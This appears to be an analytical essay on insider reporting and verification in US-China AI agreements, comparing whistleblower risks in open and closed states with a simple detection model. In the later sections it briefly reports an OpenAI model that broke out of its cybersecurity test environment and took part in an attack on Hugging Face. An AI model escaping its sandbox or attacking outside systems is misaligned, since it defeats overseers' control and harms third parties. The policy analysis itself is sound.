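# Insider Reporting in AI Agreements: Are Open States More Exposed than Authoritarian Ones?

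## What insider reporting is, and the argument that it exposes open states more

Governments worried about frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, could agree to limit how companies and states build them. The agreement might cap the computation used to train a model or the size of data centres, and each government that signed would want to know whether the others were complying. Some of that information could come from insider reporting, the deliberate disclosure of a suspected violation by someone who learned of it through their work. For example, an engineer might report that her employer is running a cluster of chips it left out of its declaration. Such reporting is much safer in some countries than in others, so critics can object that it would mostly expose the open societies that signed.

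Rivals want verification because keeping such a promise alone puts a state at a disadvantage. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) expect nations to be much more willing to agree to rules that they can reliably verify. They use "verification" to mean detecting non-compliance, ideally with high reliability and before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. The detection probability is the chance that someone discovers a violation in time to matter. The verifier is the body or state that checks compliance, and the inspected party is the state or company being checked. Much of the difficulty comes from undeclared activity, which is AI work or computing capacity that a party failed to report as the agreement required.

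Technical verification uses devices and data, from satellites to security features in chips, to look for undeclared activity. Personnel-based verification relies on people, through voluntary reports, interviews with staff, and human intelligence, which is information from spies and their sources. Wasil and colleagues include whistleblowers among their ten methods because insiders may know of facilities that no outside sensor would detect. They count local residents too, though a neighbour who sees lorries arriving at night is not an insider in the narrower sense used above.

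### Reports, leaks, interviews and espionage

In a voluntary report, an insider tells the verifier, or an office named in the agreement, about a suspected breach. An insider may instead leak to the press, but a leak reaches everyone at once, including the rival, and may disclose things unrelated to the agreement. In an interview, the verifier starts the conversation, usually with the inspected party's knowledge, so a refusal to produce a particular employee is itself informative. In espionage, a foreign intelligence service recruits an insider through payment or persuasion and keeps the information for its own government. The insider normally breaks his own country's law by providing it.

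The boundaries are not very firm. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying insiders for verified information, and an inspected state could easily see a foreign reward for its engineers as an attempt to recruit them as spies. Insider reporting differs mainly in that the parties can make it lawful in advance by writing into the agreement that employees may contact the verifier, though a closed state might not honour that clause.

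"Open" and "closed" describe how freely insiders, the press and the courts can reveal what a government wants to hide. Openness is a matter of degree, and it can vary within one country. An American engineer at a commercial AI company may be able to turn to a lawyer, a newspaper or a member of Congress, while an American on a classified project risks prison for telling a reporter the same thing. A closed state might tolerate complaints about a company's products but punish any mention of a military programme. Comparing the United States as a whole with China as a whole is therefore rough. It is better to compare the places where each government would hide a violation, which would presumably be the most secretive it has. This probably narrows the gap in exposure between open and closed states somewhat, but it seems very unlikely to close it.

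### The argument in five steps

The difference between two parties in how likely their violations or secrets are to come out through insiders is the exposure asymmetry. The objection built on it runs like this:

1. Verifiers under the agreement rely on insiders.
2. Insiders in open states report more than insiders in closed states.
3. So the open state's violations and secrets come out more often.
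4. So the agreement binds the open state, while its closed rival can cheat.
5. So the agreement is unacceptable to the open state, unless technical verification fills the gap.

Whether Step 1 holds depends on how the verification regime is designed. Wasil and colleagues would combine several methods, like layers of Swiss cheese, so that the strengths of some cover the weaknesses of others. The verifier would then lose only one of several layers if insiders stayed silent. Their silence would be far more damaging if they were the main source of information. Step 2 is a factual claim, and it is plausible because people speak less where speaking is dangerous.

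The argument depends most on step 4, which is also the easiest step to accept too quickly. The closed state can cheat safely only if its violation also escapes every other method of detection and its leaders are comfortable with the smaller but remaining chance that one engineer talks. Step 5 needs a comparison with having no agreement, which critics can easily leave out. Without an agreement, the closed rival can go ahead without cheating because nothing forbids it. An open state could therefore rationally accept an agreement that catches its rival less often than itself, if it still restrains the rival more than having no agreement would.

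### Violations, secrets and false alarms

Step 3 conflates things that an open state has very different reasons to mind. Suppose an employee of an American AI company contacts an inspector about a training run.

She may be right that the run breaks the agreement. Verification is meant to expose real violations, so an open state can hardly object to that in itself. It can only object that the same run in a closed state would have stayed hidden. A government that keeps its word, and can make its companies keep it too, loses nothing from this exposure except the option of cheating later.

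She may also reveal lawful secrets. To explain why the run looks wrong, she might describe the training method, the number and location of the chips, or a military customer, all of it lawful and useful to a competitor. Revealing these secrets hurts even a fully compliant state, so it is more awkward for defenders of an agreement than the exposure of a violation. American officials already treat this sort of loss as serious. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that on 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy the output of American models. China called the accusation groundless.

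The insider may also be mistaken. The run she reports might fall under an exemption that her managers never explained to her, or she might have misread a log. Her report then leads to an inspection of innocent conduct, and perhaps a public accusation from the rival. A state with many willing reporters will produce more of these false alarms than a state with none, even if both behave equally well, so a simple count of complaints would make the open state look worse. But an open state can clear itself more easily, because inspectors can question other employees who are free to contradict her.

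### The Cold War version

The worry predates AI. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute in Washington, published a version of it in August 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union were close to banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In that paper, *The Verification Issue*, Dewey (1987) wrote that the open and adversarial American political system forces Washington to comply with an arms control agreement. He added that Moscow could learn what it needed to know just by following "the U.S. media, public debate, and congressional hearings". He argued that the United States could have no such confidence in Soviet compliance, given Soviet treaty violations and what he called Moscow's obsessive secrecy.

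Dewey's examples illustrate the other half of step 4, in which the rival cheats. If the United States kept to a ban on nuclear tests while the Soviet Union went on testing undetected, only the Soviet Union would modernise its arsenal. He also worried that the starting count could be wrong. If Moscow accepted an American estimate of 440 launchers for its SS-20 missile when it really had 800, a cut by half would leave 400 launchers, not the 220 the West expected. A hidden stock of AI chips would distort an agreement on computing capacity in the same way.

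Dewey's best evidence is the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the United States held to be a violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. He writes that it went unnoticed for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for it. The building was enormous and the Americans had satellites, but they lacked a reason to point the cameras there, which an insider can supply in one sentence.

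Dewey's remedy was stricter verification. The Reagan administration had replaced the 1970s standard of "adequate" verification with "effective" verification, which required the United States to detect any significant violation in time to respond. Dewey doubted that national technical means, a state's own monitoring by satellite and signals interception, could meet that standard alone. He also wanted inspectors on the ground, but warned that the Soviets could evade them too.

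He was an advocate writing to influence a live negotiation, so his confidence that openness "forces" American compliance calls for some caution. More importantly, his argument is about openness in general. In his account, exposure comes from the press and Congress, not from people reporting to an inspector. If a rival can learn so much from American newspapers, then removing insider reporting from an AI agreement would leave much of the asymmetry in place. A recent event partly supports this. Lim and Kok mention the July 2026 attack in which some 700 OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and officials in Beijing could read about it without an informant.

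### What AI authors have said, and what they have left implied

Wasil and colleagues state a mild form of step 1, in which insiders are one source among many, and supply part of step 2. They write that determined adversaries might physically or digitally block employees from contacting a verifying authority, and that a state could evade whistleblowers through secrecy measures or by keeping the organisation small. They propose regular in-person interviews as a possible answer. However, their discussion of whistleblowers does not distinguish open states from closed ones, so readers have to infer that closed states would block employees more successfully.

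They classify whistleblowers under national technical means, a term they use more broadly than Dewey does, for any method that a nation can apply without the suspect's approval. This makes it easy to miss that an insider's own government is best placed to provide several of the incentives they recommend, including job protection and legal support. A foreign verifier can offer an engineer in a closed state money and an anonymous channel, but it cannot protect her job. The precedent they cite is also domestic. It is a US programme that pays people who report securities fraud between 10 and 30 per cent of the resulting penalties. In one case it paid $83 million in awards after three whistleblowers exposed misuse of customer funds at the bank Merrill Lynch. This is decent evidence that an open state can get its own insiders to talk, but it is little evidence about insiders in other states.

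Steps 3 to 5 are at most implied. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, has claimed that China's compliance cannot be verified, which comes close to the second half of step 4. The complete argument is reconstructed from such pieces and should not be attributed to any author writing about AI.

### US-China talks in 2026

Washington and Beijing have so far discussed much less than a verified limit on frontier AI. In Beijing in May, Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalise it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September. China's commerce ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* reports that Bessent hoped to work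 towards protocols on major risks such as runaway AI agents.

Days later the two presidents met in Washington and agreed to create a channel for AI incidents (*Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, The Korea Times, 2026). The White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after Trump's preferred term for AI, would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that an alert system requires the two sides only to acknowledge shared vulnerabilities, not to establish strategic trust first. That is a fair point, but a hotline falls far short of verification because it carries only what a government has decided to tell its rival. Insider reports matter most when the government has decided to keep quiet.

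On 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a vaguer version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks and ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

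The military understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted on 28 November that neither side had explained how it would work. The promise would be unusually hard to check from outside. The people in the room know whether an officer weighed a strike or just approved what the machine proposed, but satellite images cannot show this.

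Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of their content or timing. According to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*, he had called minimal safeguards a positive thing in Shenzhen, and when reporters asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions. The US and China had set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from 聯合新聞網. Whether officials met that day is unconfirmed.

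## How a report gets from an insider to an inspector, and where a state can stop it

Before an inspector learns anything useful, an insider must know the fact, recognise it as a violation, be willing to speak, find a safe channel and convince whoever is listening. The objection to insider reporting rests on the assumption that people in open states talk and people in closed states keep quiet. That is roughly right, but talking comes fairly late in the process. The chance that a useful report arrives is the product of the chances of all five steps, so a government that pushes one of them close to zero can neglect the rest.

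### Who would know

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) list the employees who would have information about each kind of violation. Their working paper for the research organisation RAND, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, covers projects that use thousands of AI chips for months.

| Violation | People likely to know, according to Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|
| A declared training run or deployment differs from its declaration | Researchers and engineers on the project; officials and managers who order or coordinate the deception; specialists who defeat the monitoring devices |
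| A known data centre runs undeclared work | Researchers on the hidden work, or on lawful work altered to cover for it; officials and managers; specialists who defeat the monitoring; staff who manage or oversee the computing cluster |
| A party hides a data centre or a stock of chips | Researchers on the hidden work, or on lawful work altered to cover for it; officials and managers; people who divert chips or break their locks; construction, maintenance and security crews; suppliers of chips, energy and equipment; cluster designers; finance, procurement and legal staff |

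A hidden data centre has by far the most witnesses. Many of them, such as electricians and purchasing clerks, can report a building full of chips without knowing anything about AI. A false declaration about a run that everyone knows is happening probably has the fewest witnesses, because most of the staff see work that looks normal.

Large AI projects have had many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers named in their papers on three models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI named 287 people for GPT-4 (85 of them core contributors), Meta named 529 for Llama 3 (222 core) and Google DeepMind named 1,254 for Gemini (712 core). The companies defined contributors differently. OpenAI's list leaves out the Microsoft staff who supported the computing infrastructure, and builders, guards and suppliers are probably missing from all three. But someone who wrote test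 questions for a model may count as a contributor without knowing how large the training run was, so the number of people who could report a particular breach might be well below the published count.

A violator would also use fewer people than an ordinary commercial project and choose them more carefully. It could compartmentalise the work so that nobody outside a small coordinating group sees the whole. One team installs the chips, another prepares the data, and a third runs code without learning what the finished model is for. A closed state can do this thoroughly because it can move the work into a military institute, vet the staff for loyalty and monitor them. Baker and colleagues concede that using a small group of vetted and surveilled people could weaken personnel-based verification.

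Compartmentalisation makes it harder to fix a failing training run, because the engineers need to see each other's work. American companies restrict internal access too, if only to prevent theft. Commercial laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou therefore probably have similar numbers of people who know what the laboratory is doing. The difference becomes large when the Chinese work moves into a secret institute while the American work stays in a company.

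Automation could reduce the number of potential witnesses in every state. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain as managers, data centre builders and overseers even if AI systems take over the engineering. They also suggest a rule could require automated engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating state could remove that behaviour, but whoever removed it would become a potential witness.

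### Knowing that it is a violation

An engineer can have evidence of a violation without realising it. Suppose she maintains a cluster of 20,000 chips and her employer has declared 12,000. She knows the real number, but the declaration is confidential, so she can't compare the two. Baker and colleagues would let employees read the declarations that concern their own work, on a computer that representatives of both sides supervise without seeing the screen. The engineer could then notice the discrepancy even if she had never suspected anything.

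In the United States, the obstacle so far has been legal. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while the risks that worried them were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). An agreement would remove much of this problem if Congress wrote its limits into American law, because an employee who reported a breach would then be reporting an illegal act.

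Americans who are unsure can also ask independent experts questions anonymously through the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies. They can do this without revealing confidential information.

A Chinese engineer could presumably also read the text of an agreement. But a run ordered by the government would reach him with official approval, and he might reasonably assume that a national security exemption covered it. To find out, he would have to ask a colleague or a superior, and just asking could mark him as unreliable.

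### What speaking costs an American

The main threats to an employee of an American AI company are financial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but Sayidali and colleagues stress that the law had given him little protection. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, says severance and nondisclosure agreements deter reports to the federal government, including Congress.

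The pay at stake is large enough to keep people quiet without any explicit threat. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, cite self-reported data in which the median engineer at Anthropic earns about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. Many engineers also depend on their employer for a visa, so they can lose the right to stay in the country if they are dismissed. Safety researchers face a further problem because raising concerns is part of their job, and an employer can argue that doing so was ordinary work rather than whistleblowing.

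Retaliation is hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages the people still inside from reporting.

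Congress has not yet passed a law for AI whistleblowers. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of danger to the public but protects only government employees. Private-sector workers rely on statutes tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing. Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) in May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Employees who suffered retaliation could win back their job and twice the pay they lost.

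Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical language, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence authorisation act. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that act as unfinished and politically uncertain on 17 November. Bills not enacted before the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

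State law fills only some of the gaps. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects warnings about dangers from AI only if the feared harm exceeds 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A training run slightly above an agreed limit would not obviously qualify. New York's general whistleblower law has a lower threshold and covers dangers to public health and safety, but most states protect only reports of illegal acts. These protections may change. A draft federal package would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The package has its own whistleblower provisions.

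American insiders do report wrongdoing despite this. Ganz and Koch cite research that found whistleblowers uncovered 40 per cent of fraud in other industries and internal audits 16.5 per cent. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) cites a 2007 report with similar figures of 43 per cent for whistleblowers and 19 per cent for professional auditors. Both sets of figures cover only detected fraud, so they show that insiders uncover more fraud than auditors, but not how often insiders keep quiet and the fraud succeeds.

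### What it costs in China and Russia

In China, insiders who report to an inspector can face prison. Article 111 of the Criminal Law punishes anyone who unlawfully supplies state secrets or "intelligence" to an organisation or person abroad. The normal sentence is five to ten years, rising to life in especially serious cases, and another article permits the death penalty for the most serious harm. China's Supreme People's Court has interpreted "intelligence" to include unpublished matters that affect national security or interests, so the information need not be marked secret. An international inspector counts as an organisation or person abroad under this law unless the government agrees otherwise. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 also requires citizens to support the state's intelligence work and keep its secrets.

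Exit controls can stop a witness from leaving, and the authorities can pressure the relatives of one who gets out. An American who reports her employer may lose a lot of money, but she does not normally have to consider her parents' safety.

Russian law is at least as severe and explicitly mentions international bodies. Treason includes helping a foreign state or an international organisation against Russia's security, and has been punishable by life in prison since 2023. A separate article added in 2022 punishes confidential cooperation with such bodies by up to eight years in prison, even if the person reveals no secrets. Russian courts have convicted scientists over contacts that their colleagues considered routine. Two hypersonics specialists from an institute in Novosibirsk were sentenced to 14 and 15 years in 2024, although colleagues had said in an open letter that reviewers had checked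 the group's papers for secrets before publication.

Russia also differs from China in that many of its technology workers left after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. They can speak more freely abroad than they could at home, but their knowledge of Russian projects goes out of date, and any relatives still in Russia remain exposed to reprisals.

Insiders may stay silent out of patriotism as well as fear of punishment. An engineer in either country might think her government has broken the agreement and still refuse to help a rival. Patriotism probably matters less when an American reports a company to an American regulator than when she reports her own government to an inspector who may tell Beijing. The record of American corporate whistleblowing is therefore a weak guide to how Americans would behave under an agreement with China.

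### Where a report can lawfully go

American whistleblower protection mostly covers reports made within the country. Grassley's bill would protect warnings to Congress, the Justice Department or the employee's own boss, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792* (2026). None of these is a foreign or international inspector. Ganz and Koch do not even recommend protecting disclosure to the public, because it has no precedent in the United States. Wasil and colleagues list cooperation on cross-border whistleblower protection among their incentives, and it may be the most important of them for getting reports to an international inspector.

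Federal trade secrets law has a similar limit. It gives immunity to someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but not to someone who reveals one to a foreign inspector. Passing a trade secret to benefit a foreign government can bring 15 years in prison.

The rules on defence secrets are harsher still. Under the Espionage Act, a person who wilfully gives national defence information to anyone not entitled to receive it, which would include an international inspector without clearance, faces up to ten years in prison. Delivering such information to a foreign government, with reason to believe that it will injure the United States or help the foreign state, can bring life imprisonment or, in a few circumstances, death. A good motive is not a recognised defence. On paper, an American who hands a classified training record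 to a Chinese inspector is not much better off than a Chinese engineer who hands one to an American inspector.

A clause that let employees contact the inspectorate would change this only if Congress passed a law to implement it. Chinese employees would have less reason than Americans to trust such a clause, because Americans could at least expect an independent court to interpret it.

Domestic channels work well in both countries as long as the government is not the violator. China encourages some kinds of whistleblowing, and in 2019 its State Council called for rewards and strict protection for insiders who report serious breaches of regulation. If a Chinese company hid a cluster from both Beijing and the inspectors, an employee might benefit from telling a regulator. If Beijing had ordered the concealment, telling a regulator would not help, because the regulator works for the same government.

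An American in that position can look for a part of the state that opposes the president, whereas China has no opposition committee with the power to summon officials. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, while Donald Trump remains in office, and that incoming committee chairs have promised oversight of AI companies.

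Reaching an inspector in secret is also physically harder in a closed state. Baker and colleagues note that standard tools for private communication, such as the anonymity network Tor, do not protect someone who is on camera or whose computer the state has already compromised. China also blocks many of these tools and requires users to register phones and online accounts under their real names. Routine visits to a building that the inspectors control could help, but they require the host state's cooperation.

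### Convincing the inspector

Inspectors have to decide whether a report is true. To check a tip about an American laboratory, they could question other employees, obtain documents through a court, or wait for reporters to find a second source.

A single anonymous message from China would be much harder to assess. Its author might be an honest engineer, a disgruntled one, or an intelligence officer who hopes to embarrass the inspectors with a false alarm. Interviewing colleagues could expose the source, and colleagues under surveillance would probably deny the allegation even if it were true.

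The importance of the source's reputation depends on the violation. If the message gives the location of a building, inspectors can check it by satellite within days, so the source's reputation hardly matters. But no outside observation will settle a claim about what happened inside a declared training run. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors respond to ambiguous evidence by requesting clarification, then conducting a focused investigation and more intrusive checks if necessary. They would also pay rewards only after independent confirmation, which discourages false claims but leaves honest insiders unpaid in places where nobody can confirm their reports.

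American institutions do not always respond well either. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer told the Federal Trade Commission and the company's board that an image generator was producing violent content, and Cortese and colleagues write that Microsoft allegedly kept marketing it without significant changes. Ganz and Koch consider the main deterrent to reporting to be the expectation that nothing will happen. An inspectorate that ignored its first good tip would therefore probably receive few others. Ganz and Koch want agencies to have technical AI expertise and to meet deadlines like those in the European Union, where authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months.

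### What came out of American laboratories in 2026

Outsiders learned a good deal about American AI companies in 2026. They learned, for example, that the OpenAI model behind the July attack on Hugging Face had been undergoing cybersecurity evaluations and had broken out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability, as Sayidali and colleagues describe. A model's behaviour under test is close to what an inspector would want to know.

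By mid-September, an Anthropic researcher had resigned and written in a public thread that AI could "kill us all in a decade" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Newspapers also covered the dispute over the executive OpenAI dismissed in January.

These cases show that news gets out of commercial laboratories in the United States, but they are weaker evidence about insider reporting as defined here. The resigning researcher gave a forecast and a warning but did not disclose a breach. The attack on Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, so it could have come to light without an insider. None of these cases revealed a secret data centre or training run. There may have been nothing of the kind to reveal, or the people who knew may have kept quiet.

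Some information also gets out of Chinese laboratories. In 2025 an anonymous author who claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models accused the team of copying a competitor's model, which Huawei denied. Because the accusation was against a company, it is weak evidence about whether anyone would expose a project that the state wanted to hide.

### If American frontier work were classified

Much of the American advantage in openness comes from private companies developing frontier AI. If the government classified that work, almost every stage of a report's path from insider to inspector would change. Fewer people would know about any one project, because access would depend on clearance and a need to know. Non-citizens, who make up a large share of the workforce, would mostly lose access. The remaining staff would have passed background checks and would risk prison for a disclosure that might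 previously have cost them their shares.

These insiders would also have fewer lawful channels for reporting. A cleared employee can take a complaint to an inspector general or to the intelligence committees in Congress, but those bodies receive it in secret and cannot simply forward it to an international inspectorate. Contractors would probably do much of the work, and Congress is still changing their protections. Newsroom America reported that a Senate bill to expand whistleblower protections for contractors was on the House's floor list for 30 November 2026.

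The United States has not done this, though the government is seeking more access to developers' models. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government early access. A bill introduced in November would require them to give the National Security Agency access to certain powerful models before release, along with information about training and safety tests, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Neither measure would classify the work itself, but both could give more of the sensitive detail to people who are used to keeping secrets.

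Classification would narrow the gap with China but not close it. American secrets still reach the press, including conclusions that intelligence officials would normally keep secret. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report of 29 October 2026 that US intelligence officials had concluded that a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset. An American who leaked from a classified AI project would face prosecution, but she could hire a lawyer and get a public trial, and reporters could publish her account before the trial began.

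## How much the difference changes the odds of catching a violation

A Chinese engineer who risks prison is much less likely to report a violation than an American engineer who risks losing her company shares. The violation may still be discovered, because one report is enough and a large project has hundreds of people who could make it.

A simple model shows how far numbers can compensate for fear. Suppose that N people know about a violation, and that each has the same chance p of getting a useful report to the inspectors while it still matters, say within a year. Suppose also that they decide independently. One person fails to report with probability 1 − p, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one report is therefore:

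1 − (1 − p)^N

N counts only people who already know the facts, so p is the chance that any one of them completes the remaining steps to a successful report. An American insider might have a 50 per cent chance of recognising the violation, a 10 per cent chance of being willing to speak, a 40 per cent chance of finding a safe channel and a 50 per cent chance of convincing the inspectors. Multiplying these gives p = 0.01. If willingness in a closed state is only 1 per cent and the chance of finding a safe channel is 20 per cent, p falls to 0.0005. Nobody has measured these chances, and all the values of p in the model are illustrative.

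OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4. If that many insiders knew of a violation (N = 287), the chance of at least one report would be about 94 per cent in the open state and about 13 per cent in the closed one. Each insider in the closed state is 20 times less likely to report, but the violation is only about seven times less likely to be reported by anyone. If the violator cuts the group to 50 people, the chances fall to about 40 per cent and 2.5 per cent, which makes a report about 16 times less likely in the closed state.

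The chance of a report rises with the number of people involved. With 1,254 people, the number Google DeepMind named for Gemini, it rises to 47 per cent in the closed state and is practically certain in the open state. With 5,000, which might include the builders and suppliers of a hidden data centre, it reaches 92 per cent in the closed state. For these values of p, the gap in percentage points between the two states is widest at around 300 people, so it is close to its largest for a project the size of GPT-4.

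### What silence is worth

Inspectors will usually receive no insider reports, and they have to decide how much that should lower their suspicion. Suppose they start with a 20 per cent suspicion that an open state is cheating, and that only real violations produce reports. Out of 100 such states, 20 cheat, and insiders expose all but about one of them. The 80 honest states produce no reports either, so the chance that a state with no reports is cheating is about 1.4 per cent, down from 20 per cent.

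If 20 out of 100 closed states cheat, about 17 of them will do so without an insider reporting it. The 80 compliant states produce no reports either, so cheats make up 17 of the 97 states without a report, and the chance that such a state is cheating falls only from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent. After a year without reports, Beijing would be almost sure that the United States was complying, while Washington would be about as suspicious of China as before.

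This difference matters because an agreement has to reassure its members as well as catch cheats. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, bases the agreement's effectiveness on the parties' "justified confidence" that others are not doing prohibited work. Insider reporting alone would give the two sides very different levels of that confidence.

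Waiting longer for a report helps somewhat. If a violation lasted five years and each year carried an independent 13 per cent chance of a report, five years without one would lower the estimated probability that the closed state is violating the agreement to about 11 per cent. But people who keep quiet in the first year are probably more likely than average to keep quiet in the second, and a rival may need only a few months to train the model it wants.

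The starting figure of 20 per cent is arbitrary, though zero would be hard to defend. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. It estimates that further tracing would still leave about a million unaccounted for. That is enough for a large secret cluster, though it is not evidence that a government is hiding them.

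### When the odds are high enough to deter

A modest chance of detection can be enough if getting caught is costly. Let D be the detection probability, G the gain from undetected cheating and L the loss from getting caught, both measured against complying. A cheating state gains G with probability 1 − D and loses L with probability D, so its expected gain is:

(1 − D)G − DL

The expected payoff from a violation is negative when D is greater than G/(G + L), and a government that weighs gains and losses in this way will then comply. If the gain and loss are equal, the detection probability must be above 50 per cent. If the loss is nine times the gain, it only has to be above 10 per cent.

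The table applies this to three project sizes, as if insiders were the only means of detection. The last column gives the loss needed to deter cheating, as a multiple of the gain from cheating.

| People who know | State | Chance of at least one report | Suspicion after silence, starting from 20% | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Open | 40% | 13% | 1.5 times the gain |
| 50 | Closed | 2.5% | 19.6% | 39 times |
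| 287 | Open | 94% | 1.4% | 0.06 times |
| 287 | Closed | 13% | 18% | 6.5 times |
| 1,254 | Open | Over 99.9% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.01 times |
| 1,254 | Closed | 47% | 12% | 1.1 times |

A closed state with 287 informed people might well be deterred, because it could conceivably lose 6.5 times what it hoped to gain if discovery brought severe sanctions or restarted a race it expects to lose. With only 50 informed people, deterrence would require a loss of 39 times the gain, which is much harder to imagine. A closed state that can violate the agreement with 50 trusted people therefore has little to fear from insiders.

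Penalties can partly make up for weak detection. Raising the loss from five to ten times the gain lowers the required detection probability from about 17 per cent to 9 per cent, below the closed state's 13 per cent. But a larger penalty adds to L only if the other parties are willing to impose it and the state believes they would.

How much a government expects to gain by cheating depends on what its leaders think advanced AI would do for them. The draft treaty describes a race to superintelligence as "lose-lose", and a government that agreed would expect to gain little, while one that expected a decisive military advantage would see a great deal to gain. The draft's commentary warns that, without a credible threat of detection, parties may fear that rivals will cheat even though everyone would lose from the race.

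D leaves out discoveries that come too late to matter. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) reports a similar point by the philosopher David Coady, that many conspiracies need only temporary secrecy to succeed. A report that arrives after a state has trained and copied a forbidden model may justify punishment, but the state keeps the model.

Leaders also act on their own estimate of D, which may be too high if they distrust their scientists or too low if their security service promises them that the scientists are perfectly loyal. The estimate must account for satellites, foreign spies and other methods of detection besides insiders. *How to Catch a GPU* considers the combined reach of intelligence agencies hard to estimate from public information.

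### What happens when insiders do not decide independently

The 94 per cent figure for the open state is fragile because if one insider is afraid to talk, their colleagues probably are too. They work under the same contracts, hear the same speeches from management and follow the same news.

Suppose there is an even chance that everyone stays silent, perhaps because the company has just sued a former employee, and that otherwise each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance of at least one report from the open state's 287 insiders falls from 94 per cent to about 50 per cent. A year of silence would then lower a 20 per cent suspicion of a violation only to 11 per cent. In the closed state, the chance of a report barely changes, falling from 13.4 to 12.5 per cent. Shared fear therefore narrows the gap between the two states, mostly by making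 a report from the open state less likely.

Insiders can also encourage each other to speak. Once one person has spoken, colleagues may feel safe enough to confirm the story. Their confirmation makes the first report easier to believe, but it does not raise the chance that someone makes one.

### Choosing people who will keep quiet

Picking loyal staff, which lowers p, could matter more than shrinking the group, because a few people may account for most of the risk. If 28 people on a project each had a 10 per cent chance of reporting and the other 259 each had a 0.02 per cent chance, the average would again be about 1 per cent, and the chance of at least one report would be 95 per cent. If the violator identified and removed the 28, that chance would fall to 5 per cent, although nine-tenths of the staff would remain.

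The 28 would be difficult to find. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that at least 87 per cent of the whistleblowers it examined seemed to have at least partly moral motives, and that between 57 and 67 per cent suffered retaliation. A background check may reveal debts and expensive habits, but it often misses moral convictions. A closed state can search private messages for signs of them, which gives its vetting an advantage over an American company's. But the 30 cases include only people who spoke up, so they cannot show how many colleagues in similar positions stayed silent.

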